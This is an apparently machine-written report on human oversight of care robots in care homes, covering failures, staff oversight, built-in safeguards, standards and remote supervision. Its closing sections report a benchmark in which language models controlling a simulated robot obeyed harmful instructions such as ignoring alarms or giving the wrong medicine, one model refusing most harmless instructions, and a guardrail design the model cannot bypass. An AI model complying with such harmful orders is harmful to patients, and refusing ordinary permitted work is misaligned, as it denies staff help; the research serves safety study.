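# Human oversight of care robots after deployment: escalation, remediation and institutional review

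## Care robots in care homes and how they fail

A care robot is a service robot that works in a care home with or near the residents. It may carry linen and meals, chat, walk someone to an appointment, connect a video call to a relative, or watch for falls at night. Staff shortages drive much of the interest in care robots. In Japan, 64.0 percent of special nursing homes (homes for older people who need constant care) surveyed in late 2025 were short of staff, and the average gap was 5.5 people, according to *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*, a report by 溝川 (2026) for the Welfare and Medical Service Agency.

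### The machines, and what homes use

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) groups care robots by the kind of help they give. Socially assistive robots help through talk and company. The best known is Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that can tell stories or lead exercises. Staff in one British care home used a Pepper for about an hour a day over three months, mostly with one resident at a time. How much they benefited depended on how easily they could adapt its activities, and the robot's unreliability and their own lack of time made it harder to use.

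Physically assistive robots move or support the body, and the most ambitious of them are still in the laboratory. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot with no human help during the move. Japanese robots from 2006 to 2015 had lifted real people, but a caregiver had to help, for example by raising the legs. The new robot, AIREC, moved a 15 kg mannequin in a replica bedroom. It replayed movements learned in simulation without correcting them along the way, and the same replay sometimes failed. Holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would require about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. Miller and colleagues consider safety the deeper problem, because a typical neural network controller offers no guarantee against dangerous movements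 when the situation changes slightly.

Teleoperated robots let someone elsewhere see, speak and move about in the home. That person may be a relative, a doctor or a remote operator. A remote operator watches or steers the robot from outside the home, usually for the supplier (the company that makes the robot or sells it with updates and support). In early trials in long-term care, residents took an interest in the temi, a screen on a self-driving base, as long as staff scheduled the sessions and chose the content.

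Logistics robots fetch and carry. At Shenzhen Nursing Home in China, a wheeled humanoid called X Square 0755 delivers necessities to residents' rooms, folds clothes and tidies tabletops, according to *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), a favourable account in the state-run Global Times. Other robots in the same home recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess.

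The devices in these scenes are not typical of what homes own. 厚生労働省's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a survey that Japan's health ministry ran between September and November 2025, found that 47.2 percent of residential facilities had monitoring devices, up from 30.0 percent in fiscal 2022. This category includes fixed sensors as well as robots. Bathing aids were present in 26.2 percent of facilities, transfer aids in 15.8 percent, mobility aids in 4.4 percent and communication devices in 2.9 percent. Nearly one in five of the providers that had acquired transfer aids or communication devices no longer used them, compared with fewer than one in fifty for monitoring devices. Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026) reported in June that social robots that chat with residents and remind them to take their medication have become an established part of some facilities in Germany.

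Many newer talking robots run on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind today's chatbots. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviewed the research on them. An earlier workshop version, *A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 22 studies from 2023 to 2025. In most of the systems, the model adds conversation to an existing robot such as Pepper and leaves its movement controls largely unchanged. A few systems give physical help, for instance with feeding or exercises. In these, the model usually interprets a spoken request and the robot acts within a small set of permitted functions. None of the mobile or physically assistive robots in the review could continuously perceive its surroundings, work out what a person needed and carry out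 new physical behaviour in real time.

There is little evidence that any of this improves care. Users often liked the robots better once a language model was added. In a French geriatric day-care unit, scores on a standard usability scale rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 between versions, though the team had made other technical improvements too. Few studies measured health or independence. Many lasted a single session or had no comparison with a scripted robot or a human helper, and some recruited healthy adults instead of the frail people who would use the robot.

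### The setting and the people in it

A care home is a harder place for a robot to work than a warehouse or hotel lobby. Walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands fill the corridors, and their positions usually change from day to day. Evacuation routes must stay clear, which limits where a large robot can wait, turn or charge. Televisions and overlapping conversations drown out speech, and speech recognition already works poorly on hesitant older voices. Care homes have more technical help than private households, but it may be only a maintenance team and a nurse who has learned to reset the robot. Staff rotate, so that nurse may be off shift when the robot stops. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may simply disable a system whose alerts add to their mental load.

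Dementia makes all of this harder, because a resident may forget what the robot is or the name that wakes it. Qiu and colleagues cite a comparison of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot, in which people in dementia care found the robot the most mentally demanding because they had to use a wake name. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, found a recurring worry that robots shaped like people or animals will deceive residents with dementia about what the robots are. It also identified a less obvious risk, that residents who rely less on other people may come to depend on the robot and be in difficulty when it breaks down.

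Several parties have a stake in how the robot behaves. It is meant to benefit the resident, but care staff often operate it, and they also answer its alerts. Relatives call through the robot or rely on it for reassurance, and its recordings may include details of their own lives. The manager acts for the care provider, the organisation that runs the home and deploys the robot, and has to consider infection control, reliability and inspections. The supplier updates the robot and supports it remotely. Public authorities set minimum rules on safety and privacy.

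Even a robot with a single task can affect many people. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) recruited residents, caregivers, relatives, therapists and bystanders to study a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy and guide them there. Interests differ among the people involved. Clinicians may want detailed data that a resident would rather nobody kept, and families may value human contact while staff value the time a robot saves.

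### Two kinds of control, four kinds of failure

Safety controls prevent physical or psychological harm. They include speed limits, protective stops when something comes too close, and no-go areas at the top of staircases. Privacy controls limit what the robot senses, stores or shares. Examples are processing data on the device, a mute switch, early deletion of data, and maps that record the shape of a room without images.

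Kim and colleagues, whose work Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, asked caregivers and medical staff what a robot should do if it is filming an older person in the bathroom to detect falls and the person asks it to stop. Medical staff wanted it to stop at once, out of concern for the person's dignity. Caregivers saw the monitoring as part of their duty, even if it somewhat compromised dignity and autonomy. The designers then turned to software that analyses joint movements in the camera images without storing the footage. This eases the conflict but does not satisfy a resident who objects to any camera in the bathroom.

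When a care robot or its controls fail, the failure may be physical, informational, conversational or one of service. The clearest recent examples of physical failure come from restaurants, where delivery robots move among the public. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reported that a child in South Korea collided with a serving robot carrying hot soup in November 2026 and suffered second-degree burns. The parent blamed the lack of a cover or a lower shelf for hot dishes, according to 김 (2026), in *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중*. This is only one side's account, and a criminal complaint is under way. A care home resident using a walking frame would have been no more able to step aside than the child was.

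A Chinese case shows how a court can divide blame for such a collision. In March 2024, a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked down a running child not yet four years old and cut the child's brow. The court made the restaurant bear half the loss because it could not prove that it had taken adequate precautions, and because the child's guardian had not kept proper watch. The People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) adds that companies hold the operating logs, so an injured person may have the collision on film and still be unable to show why the machine moved as it did. This difficulty applies equally to care homes.

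Informational failures are harder to notice than physical ones. Suppose a software update switches a robot's image storage back on, and the robot then brings an evening drink into a bedroom where a resident is undressing. The robot stores pictures of the resident, but nobody falls, no alarm sounds, and the resident may never find out.

A service failure is a task that does not get done, such as a medication reminder that does not sound, a delivery blocked by a hoist, or a fall alert that never reaches a phone. These failures matter more as homes reorganise work around the machine. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) found that 35.8 percent of providers with monitoring devices had cut the frequency of regular night rounds. For residents who need checking at night, 20.0 percent made no regular rounds and went to rooms individually, for example when a sensor responded. In such a home, a lost alert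 can leave someone on the floor for hours, because staff cannot tell from the staff room whether the night is quiet or the sensor has failed.

Conversational failures are wrong, confusing or distressing things that the robot says. For example, a resident might ask whether she has had her evening tablets, and the robot wrongly tells her that she has. Qiu and colleagues cite open-ended conversations between Swedish older adults and a robot running GPT-3.5, in which the robot interrupted, repeated itself, lost track of the conversation and gave outdated information. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so its error rate is a poor guide to robots bought today. In another deployment, 47 percent of logged inputs ended in a stock reply because the software had low confidence in its interpretation. A stock reply is safer than a guess, but a resident who gets one about half the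 time may well stop asking.

Little is known about how often any of this happens in care homes. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies report rates of failures or near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), how often the robot called for a person, or when a carer should step in. They single out the 47 percent figure as valuable because so few teams publish comparable figures.

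### Where the human comes in

An overseer is a named person whose job is to watch the robot's work and who can intervene. Oversight is meaningful when that person can notice and understand a problem, and has the time, authority and means to change what the robot does. How much this requires of the overseer depends on when they become involved.

In one arrangement, a person approves each action before it takes effect, which engineers call keeping a human in the loop. A voice assistant in the 2026 review collects and summarizes older adults' symptoms, and a clinician reads the summary before deciding on any care. Users can also be the ones who approve. In a study of drawing with a robot, older adults preferred to judge and accept its suggestions themselves. Approval suits rare and serious steps, such as calling an ambulance. It is impractical for conversation, because nobody can approve every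 sentence in advance, and for deliveries, because a robot that needed permission at each corner would not save any work.

In another arrangement, often called human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person doesn't have to make constant decisions but must be paying attention at the right moment. This works when a robot is stuck in a doorway. If a collision unfolds within a second, the person can't react in time, so the protective stop has to halt the robot. A person watching from the corridor also can't see what a camera is storing.

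A person can also review the robot's records afterwards, including failed dockings, false alarms and unanswered alerts. Review comes too late for anyone the robot has already hurt, but it is the arrangement most likely to uncover the bedroom recordings, or a pattern of missed alerts that each shift mistook for a single glitch. A home can combine all three arrangements by requiring approval for an emergency call, having someone watch a guided walk and checking the logs monthly. A different person in a different organisation could do each of these jobs.

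Care staff, suppliers, care providers and public authorities can all agree that care robots need human oversight, but they disagree about whether it should fall to the staff on shift, the supplier's engineers and remote operators, the organisation that runs the home, or officials who can enforce the law.

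## The case for oversight by care staff

The staff on shift are the most obvious people to oversee care robots because they are already there. When a delivery robot rolls towards a resident using a walking frame, a carer may be a few steps away, while the supplier's engineer is in another city and the inspector may not visit for months. The carer can hit the stop button within seconds and can also steady the resident or pull a chair out of the way, which nobody can do from a distance.

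Carers also know the residents. For *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed nursing assistants in five care homes in Chengdu, China. One described a home where each assistant looks after particular residents until they die, so colleagues know little about those residents. Another gave the example of a resident who says "sit down" when he wants to stand up. Someone who has cared for him for years will probably understand him, but a robot that takes his words literally will not, nor will an engineer listening over a video link.

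Care staff already have a duty of safety. A nurse who finds a trolley blocking a fire exit moves it, even without a rule about trolleys. Hospital nurses in Singapore interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) likewise saw checking the robot as part of keeping patients safe. The nursing assistants in Chengdu are not licensed nurses, but an assistant who is responsible for the same few residents year after year has at least as strong a reason to step in.

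### Four conditions, one carer and one robot

A carer needs more than proximity to oversee a robot effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They argue that a person can reduce risk reliably only if she meets four conditions: she has the power to change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can choose what to do and carry it through (self-control), and wants to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

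A care home might use a robot to carry meals and hot drinks to the bedrooms, and the manager might name a carer on the evening shift as the robot's overseer.

A carer has power over the outcome if something she does makes a real difference to the robot or its effects. A stop button gives her that power if it works and she can reach it. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence a system. A broken stop button is a pseudo-option, and so is a button that pauses the robot for ten seconds if the carer needs a minute to help a resident out of its path. An unattractive option is still real if it works, such as halting the robot in the middle of dinner, which leads to cold meals and complaints.

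To use the stop button well, a care worker has to know that there is a risk and what would reduce it. Suppose the robot is standing still outside a bedroom. It may be waiting for the door to open, have lost track of its position, or be about to reverse. If all three look the same from the corridor, she can only guess whether it is safe to walk behind the robot. She needs to know what the robot is likely to do next and what pressing stop will do, for example whether the wheels will lock or she will be able to push the robot clear, but she doesn't need to understand the navigation software.

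Self-control covers attention as well as conduct. A carer with a working button and a clear display still cannot oversee a robot while she is moving a resident in a hoist and cannot let go. Exhaustion can have the same effect. Of the 31 nursing assistants in the Chengdu study, 15 worked twelve or fourteen hours a day, and 25 had only four days off a month. Boredom can also weaken attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles whose mind wanders because so little happens. But they count a split-second reflex as self-controlled, so a carer who presses the button before she has time to think is still overseeing properly.

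A failure of intentions is harder to spot. The carer may see the robot passing too close to residents and let it carry on, because stopping it would mean carrying twenty trays herself. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in a manager who must both invite only the best candidates to interview and guard against an unfair hiring tool. A long run without faults can also make an overseer careless. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely but cannot rule out ill will. This is a reason to make oversight a recognised part of the carer's job.

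### What the carer needs in practice

A home can turn these conditions into requirements and check them before the robot makes its first delivery.

Care staff need a stop control within reach, and a button on the robot may be too far away. If a robot moves at half a metre a second and a carer ten metres behind it walks at one and a half metres a second, she needs ten seconds to catch up, and the robot travels another five metres in that time. A handset on her belt would remove this delay. The stop should also leave the robot in a safe state, where it can do no further harm, such as standing still with its tray level and clear of the fire door. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists this kind of stop among its oversight measures for high-risk systems.

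The robot's state has to be visible to care staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that can go wrong when a person monitors a system: the information may not be available, the person may not notice it, or they may misread it. An amber light on the robot makes information available, but the carer still has to be able to see it from the far end of the corridor and know that it means "lost" and not "charging".

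Written task limits set out where and when the robot may go and what it may carry. They might bar it from bedrooms with closed doors, or from carrying hot drinks when most residents are walking about. A carer can then stop the robot whenever it is outside its limits, without first having to work out whether something is wrong. The same document should name one overseer for each shift. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

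The carer also needs a right to switch the robot off without blame. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to account for her decisions may be more attentive, but may also be deterred from overriding the system if she has to file a report and fears she has no good explanation. A home can avoid deterring her by accepting "it looked wrong" as a sufficient reason and having the robot log the stop.

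Training should include faults as well as normal use, since people who have seen a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them later. A trainer could block the robot's path, send it to the wrong room or let its battery run down, and have each carer deal with the problem.

Finally, someone has to cover for the time that oversight takes. If a carer spends twenty minutes a shift dealing with the robot's stops, resets and residents' questions, a home with three shifts a day has to find thirty hours of care a month elsewhere. A home that sets aside no time for this work is assuming that it takes none, though the true figure has to come from field studies.

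### What staff ask for

Three studies published in 2026 show how far these requirements match what staff want. Two are the interview studies in Singapore and Chengdu. The third, *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), compares the views of people with a healthcare background in the United States, Mexico and Chile. All three mostly record expectations, because few participants are known to have worked with a care robot.

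| Study | Participants | Method | Experience of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 16 registered nurses, aged 21 to 32, on four general wards of a Singapore hospital | Interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, October 2023 to June 2024 | Mainly pilots, demonstrations and briefings; none reported sustained hands-on use |
| An and colleagues | 31 nursing assistants in five care homes in Chengdu | Interviews of 20 to 40 minutes, September to November 2025 | 4 had direct experience, 12 had seen robots in use, 15 knew of them from news or social media |
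| Londoño and colleagues | 298 people who work in healthcare or have ties to it, 152 of them in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile | Online survey with videos of four kinds of robot, including a delivery robot | Not reported; participants judged hypothetical scenarios |

The Singapore nurses expected robots to malfunction, and one said that staff should know how to override them and take over. They wanted training before they used a robot, with time set aside during working hours, as well as small pilots and fast technical help. They also worried that the robot would create work. "It's supposed to offload us, not add on," one said. Tan and colleagues go further, recommending clear task boundaries, procedures for when the robot is out of service, and criteria for escalating a problem to someone with more authority or skill.

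The Chengdu assistants wanted written operating procedures before any robot arrived. One feared having to act on her own judgement without knowing what was right or wrong. Others asked for a trial in their own workplace, for someone to show them how to operate the robot by hand, and for a gradual start with tasks that involve no contact with residents. One wanted the buttons labelled in Chinese because staff would not understand English. Another wondered whether she would have to watch the robot for malfunctions while caring for residents. A colleague expected managers to give each assistant more residents once the robots arrived, which would use up any time the robots saved.

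The survey participants liked the delivery robot, giving it an average overall rating of 5.8 out of 7 in the United States and 6.2 in Mexico and Chile. They were also fairly confident that they could complete a job with it, at about 5.3 out of 7 in both groups. But that score didn't measure whether they could recognise a fault or stop the robot. In their written answers, participants wanted staff to still be able to intervene. One wrote that a robot for lifting patients would still need watching, so it might not save much time.

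These answers deserve more weight on some subjects than on others. A nursing assistant who has never used a robot still knows how long her shift is, which language she reads and what happens to her when something goes wrong, but she has much less basis for predicting how often a robot will need her help. Only one of the 31 assistants had direct experience of a meal-delivery robot, and that assistant wanted a running-in period to find its problems. The Singapore study took place in a hospital, where staffing and technical support may differ from those in a care home. In Chengdu, managers helped to identify the participants, which may have made some participants more guarded about their employers.

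### Who takes the blame

Blame came up in both the Chengdu interviews and the survey. One nursing assistant asked whether the robot or the assistant who had not checked in time would be at fault if the robot detected that a resident was in danger but raised no alarm. A survey participant imagined a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?"

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no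 direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had pulled its nose up so steeply that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning fell silent. Each time they began to correct the mistake, the warning sounded again. Much of the American coverage of the crash focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

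*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to healthcare. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not have, and the blame falls on the nurse, whose job is now to catch such errors.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain. The reactor operators and the pilots, by contrast, could see that something was wrong but were badly placed to correct it.

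This comparison complicates the case for making care staff the overseers. A home that gives a carer a stop button and a title, but no time to oversee the robot and no view of its state, may leave her more exposed to blame than if it had given her nothing, because after an accident others can say she could have stopped it. Elish's cases involve reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, and she writes about public perceptions, mainly American ones, rather than legal liability. Her cases show how an operator can end up being blamed, but they don't show how often this would happen to carers.

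The reply to this objection is that whoever gives the carer the duty must also give her the authority and the time. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control, all of which effective oversight also requires. If the robot knocks a resident over while the carer is behind a closed door bathing someone else, as her rota requires, she could not have prevented it and does not deserve the blame. Responsibility then lies with whoever wrote the rota or let the robot run without an overseer.

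Some evidence suggests that overseers see it this way themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. But the carer's problem is that managers and relatives will judge her, and they may not know how little choice she had.

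Employers differ in how they treat mistakes. One Chengdu assistant said the home where she works responds to them with a talk and more training. Another said that when she was new, her employer fined both her and the colleague training her before she knew they had broken a rule. Staff in the second home would have little reason to trust a promise that they may switch off the robot without blame. Carers cannot set their own rotas or cancel their own fines, so even the case for oversight by care staff depends on what their employer does.

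Even with the best employer, a carer cannot control some failures, such as a collision that is over within a second or a software update that turns on image storage without notice. If she is the named overseer for these too, she is again left to take the blame for failures she could not prevent. The home should list them in the robot's written task limits, alongside the name of whoever is responsible for each.

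## The case for safeguards built into the robot and its remote support

Oversight built into the robot and the company behind it can catch problems that carers would miss or be too slow to stop. A carer cannot stop a collision that is over within a second, but the robot's own sensors and brakes can deal with it. A carer also cannot notice that last night's software update switched on image storage, a fault that the engineers who wrote the update are best placed to catch. An automatic protective stop reacts faster than any carer, and it works the same way at 3 a.m., with two staff in the building, as it does at lunchtime.

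The supplier also sees far more robots than any single home. Suppose a docking fault affects each robot about once a year. A home with one robot will probably reset it and forget the fault, but a supplier that supports fifty will see the fault almost every week and can compare the logs.

### Limits, sensors and the protective stop

The most basic safeguards limit what the robot can do, whatever its software commands. A speed limit matters a great deal because stopping distance grows faster than speed. A robot moving at speed *v* travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before stopping, where *t* is the time its sensors and brakes take to respond and *a* is its deceleration, assumed constant. With a response time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, it needs about 18 centimetres to stop from half a metre a second and 60 centimetres from one metre a second. If the stop depended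 on a carer who took one second to notice the danger and press a handset, the distances would be about 63 centimetres and 1.5 metres.

The slower robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and in that time a resident walking towards it at 0.8 metres a second covers another 48 centimetres, so the sensor has to react while they are still about 66 centimetres apart. For a visiting grandchild running at three metres a second, the distance is about two metres. Harder braking would shorten these distances, but it could also spill hot soup on the child.

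Force limits matter when the robot touches someone by accident or when the task requires contact, such as helping a resident to stand. Area limits keep the robot out of stairwells and bathrooms. A limit drawn on a map works only while the robot tracks its position correctly, so a robot that works near stairs also needs a sensor that detects the drop.

A protective stop is usually temporary, and the robot keeps its task in memory so it can resume once the path is clear. An emergency stop is a control that a person presses, and someone must reset it before the robot moves again.

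### When stopping is not safe

The safe state after a fault depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. A delivery robot in an empty corridor can stop where it is. If it stops in front of a fire exit, it blocks the way out, and if its wheels lock when the power fails, staff can't push it away. A robot holding a resident halfway between bed and wheelchair must keep its arms powered so that it can hold her or lower her slowly, even on a failing battery.

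*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot mid-movement, still holding the pan. The paper proposes that the robot instead slow down, keep a metre away from the child rather than the usual 30 centimetres, and put the pan down somewhere further away. It would give up the plan only if it could not keep that distance. The example is hypothetical, but a robot carrying a pot of tea among people using walking frames would face much the same problem.

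The supplier therefore has to choose a safe state in advance for each task. The care provider can help by pointing out where the fire doors are and which corridors are too narrow for a stationary robot.

### When the robot should ask for help

The robot should respond to some problems by asking a question instead of stopping. If a resident with slurred speech asks for her "walker" and the robot can't tell whether she said "water", it should ask her which she meant, and call a carer if it still can't tell.

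The supplier has to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks for help. Conformal prediction, one of the methods Kim and colleagues mention, sets this threshold from data. The supplier might take 1,000 past requests for which the right action is known, and find the confidence score that the right action reached in 95 percent of them. In use, the robot keeps every action that scores at least that high. It acts if only one action is left, and asks for help if there are none or several, such as "fetch water" and "fetch walker".

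The 95 percent figure holds only if new requests resemble the old ones. A threshold set using the speech of healthy adults may fail with residents who have had strokes. Kim and colleagues warn that the models' estimates of uncertainty are often unreliable, so a robot can assign high confidence to a wrong choice and never ask for help. Lowering the threshold makes the robot ask more often. This catches more mistakes if someone is free to answer, but it also interrupts staff more.

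### Privacy controls

A privacy control can be a physical part or a software setting. A shutter over the camera, or a switch that cuts power to the microphone, keeps working regardless of software updates, and anyone in the room can see that the shutter is closed. Software can do subtler things, such as deleting images after an hour or recognising a fall without storing the picture, but a later update can undo these protections and nobody in the home will notice.

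Privacy and safety controls can conflict. A robot that isn't allowed to enter the bathroom can't find someone who has fallen there. If the robot detects people with its camera, closing the camera's shutter may disable the protective stop. The robot should therefore either have another sensor that detects people or stay still while the shutter is closed.

### What ISO 13482 covers

ISO 13482, first published in 2014 by the International Organization for Standardization, is the international safety standard for service robots. The draft of its second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), addresses hazards one by one, from batteries and sharp edges to collisions, navigation errors and the robot's autonomous decisions. For most hazards the order is the same: design the danger out, add protective devices, give users the information they need, and then check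 that the measures work. This order favours built-in safeguards, since a warning to staff comes only after the first two steps.

A separate chapter covers the control system. ISO lists its headings, which include stopping, speed, force, limits on where the robot may operate, sensing of objects and floor surfaces, status displays, and moving the robot in an emergency. New clauses cover cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts.

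The standard leaves gaps that matter in a care home. Its safety requirements fall on the manufacturer and the supplier, so compliance is little evidence about the home's own rotas or training. ISO excludes robots that are medical devices and sets no requirements for transporting people. The new edition will not apply to robots made before its publication, which includes every robot already in use in a home. The draft refers to another standard for the speeds at which people approach a machine, with a footnote instructing makers to consider whether those speeds suit elderly people and children.

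In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. ISO's bulletin of standards published in July did not include it (ISO, 2026). A home that bought a robot that month could ask the supplier to meet the 2014 edition and use the draft as a list of questions.

### Remote supervision and the MoveCare trial

In remote supervision, people outside the home monitor the robot's condition over a network, investigate faults and sometimes steer it. The European research project MoveCare tried this in 2019 and 2020 with older people living alone in Italy and Spain. *What is my Robot Doing?*, one account of the trial, reports that 13 robots were monitored for over 180 weeks. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) analyses ten of the homes over 132 weeks and excludes four other participants, two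 because of poor internet connections.

The robot, a screen on a wheeled base, located the person in the home and delivered reminders, asked questions or requested a weight measurement. Supervisors monitored it on a web page showing its position on a map, its battery level and current task, the state of the home's sensors and a timeline of events. They could replay past events at up to twenty times normal speed. In Spain, the supervisors were outside contractors who had received only a couple of briefings. They came to regard the system as essential.

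Of 1,539 such tasks, the robots completed 1,130 and failed at 177. They did not carry out the other 232, for example because the person was out or the system was offline. The robots hit nobody and damaged no furniture. But they lost track of their position 455 times in just under 14 kilometres, or about once every 30 metres. That is a good reason not to rely on a map alone to keep a robot away from stairs.

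One night early in the trial, a microphone in a man's flat registered a false call for help. The robot searched for him for about half an hour but could not reach him because he was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. It then got stuck at a half-closed door and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He cancelled the task and went back to bed. Two hours later the robot woke him again because its battery was nearly empty, and he took it back to its charger.

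He contacted the technicians the next morning. They replayed the night's events, explained what had happened and changed the system to prevent a repeat. Luperto and colleagues had tested the robot's response to a false call, an unreachable user and the night hours separately, but never all three together. The replay helped the technicians find the cause, but it came too late to help the man during the night. A log that nobody is reading at midnight can only be reviewed afterwards, so a care home that needs help at that hour has to ask the supplier who will be on duty and how quickly they will respond.

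The supervisors also spotted misunderstandings that recurred from home to home. After talking to several people, the robot stood still because they were in its way, and they thought it had broken down. Once the technicians explained this, people moved aside and stopped worrying.

Luperto and colleagues conclude that remote supervision made people more willing to accept the robot. Participants reported feeling safe while it moved, with a median score of 5 out of 5, but they all had remote support, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without it. Conditions were also easier than in a care home. None of the participants had cognitive impairment, the flats had no pets, rugs or stairs, and the robots spent 98 percent of their time idle. Remote support also depends on the network. One participant dropped out because the system did not work properly, and the team later traced the problem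 to a poor internet connection that they could not fix.

### Who may look through the cameras

The MoveCare technicians solved these problems from event records and the robot's position on a map. Caregivers could steer the robot through a separate function, but only if they asked and the person at home agreed. The robots could not map or enter bathrooms, and participants could exclude other rooms, such as the bedroom.

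A care home can't simply copy the rule about consent. A resident with dementia may not understand that the person steering the robot is in another city, and a camera in a corridor also films residents and visitors whom nobody has asked. The home and the supplier can instead agree on different levels of access. Battery and fault data could go to the supplier all the time, and a recording of an incident could go to a named engineer investigating it. A remote operator could see live pictures only while helping a stuck robot, and a light or spoken notice could tell people nearby that the operator is watching. The system should record who looked, when and why, and the home should be able to read that record.

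Remote monitoring can intrude on privacy even without pictures. The supervisors' screen in MoveCare also showed the system's estimate of which room the person was in. A few weeks of such data would reveal when someone sleeps and how often they go out. Luperto and colleagues acknowledge that collecting so much data raises ethical difficulties.

### Robots that run on language models

A protective stop can halt a robot before it hits someone, but it cannot detect that the robot is delivering the wrong tablets. This limitation matters more as suppliers use language models to plan what robots do.

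In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient the medicine labelled for another. Another language model judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

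On average, the models broke at least one principle in 54.4 percent of cases, ranging from 6.3 percent for the best model to 98.1 percent for the worst. Models were more likely to refuse instructions involving theft or obvious destruction than ones that sounded like normal clinical orders, such as changing the settings on a life-support machine. Newer models generally did better, but further training on medical material made no significant difference overall.

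Nakao and Takemoto then tested a simple defence on the 17 models with violation rates above 80 percent, adding reminders to behave responsibly before and after the instruction. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. With the reminders, one medical model refused 96.3 percent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 percent, but still broke at least one principle in more than 70 percent of the harmful cases.

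These figures do not predict how often a care robot will hurt someone, because the test involved no physical robot and all the instructions were harmful by design. Most people in a care home do not want to misuse the robot, although a confused resident might well ask it for her neighbour's tablets. The newest models in the test date from April 2026, and suppliers can already choose later ones. Still, the results are a strong reason not to count a sentence in the model's instructions as a safety control.

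They also show a trade-off between privacy and safety. The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for proprietary models, which the researchers accessed over the internet, and 72.8 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A home that wants to keep residents' conversations on the premises will probably need an open-weight model, which may be less safe unless something else checks the model's plans.

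Kim and colleagues propose such a check, arguing that a robot's safeguards should be separate from the foundation model and that the model should have no way to bypass them. One part of their design monitors what the robot perceives, plans and does. A "decision gate" can reject a plan before it starts or ask a person to clarify the request. An "action gate" then checks the movement commands and can slow, redirect or stop the robot. The design needs both gates because a collision filter can't detect the danger in handing someone a knife, while a language model that could detect it may be too slow to prevent a collision.

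In a care home, the decision gate might contain a rule that the robot never takes anything from the medicine trolley without a nurse's approval. Even if the model agreed to fetch the neighbour's tablets, the gate would stop the robot from doing it. Enforcing a rule this simple doesn't require a language model. More complicated judgements might require one, and Kim and colleagues concede that two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. They illustrate their argument for the design with imagined cases and report no trial of it.

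### Unforeseen hazards and the supplier's interests

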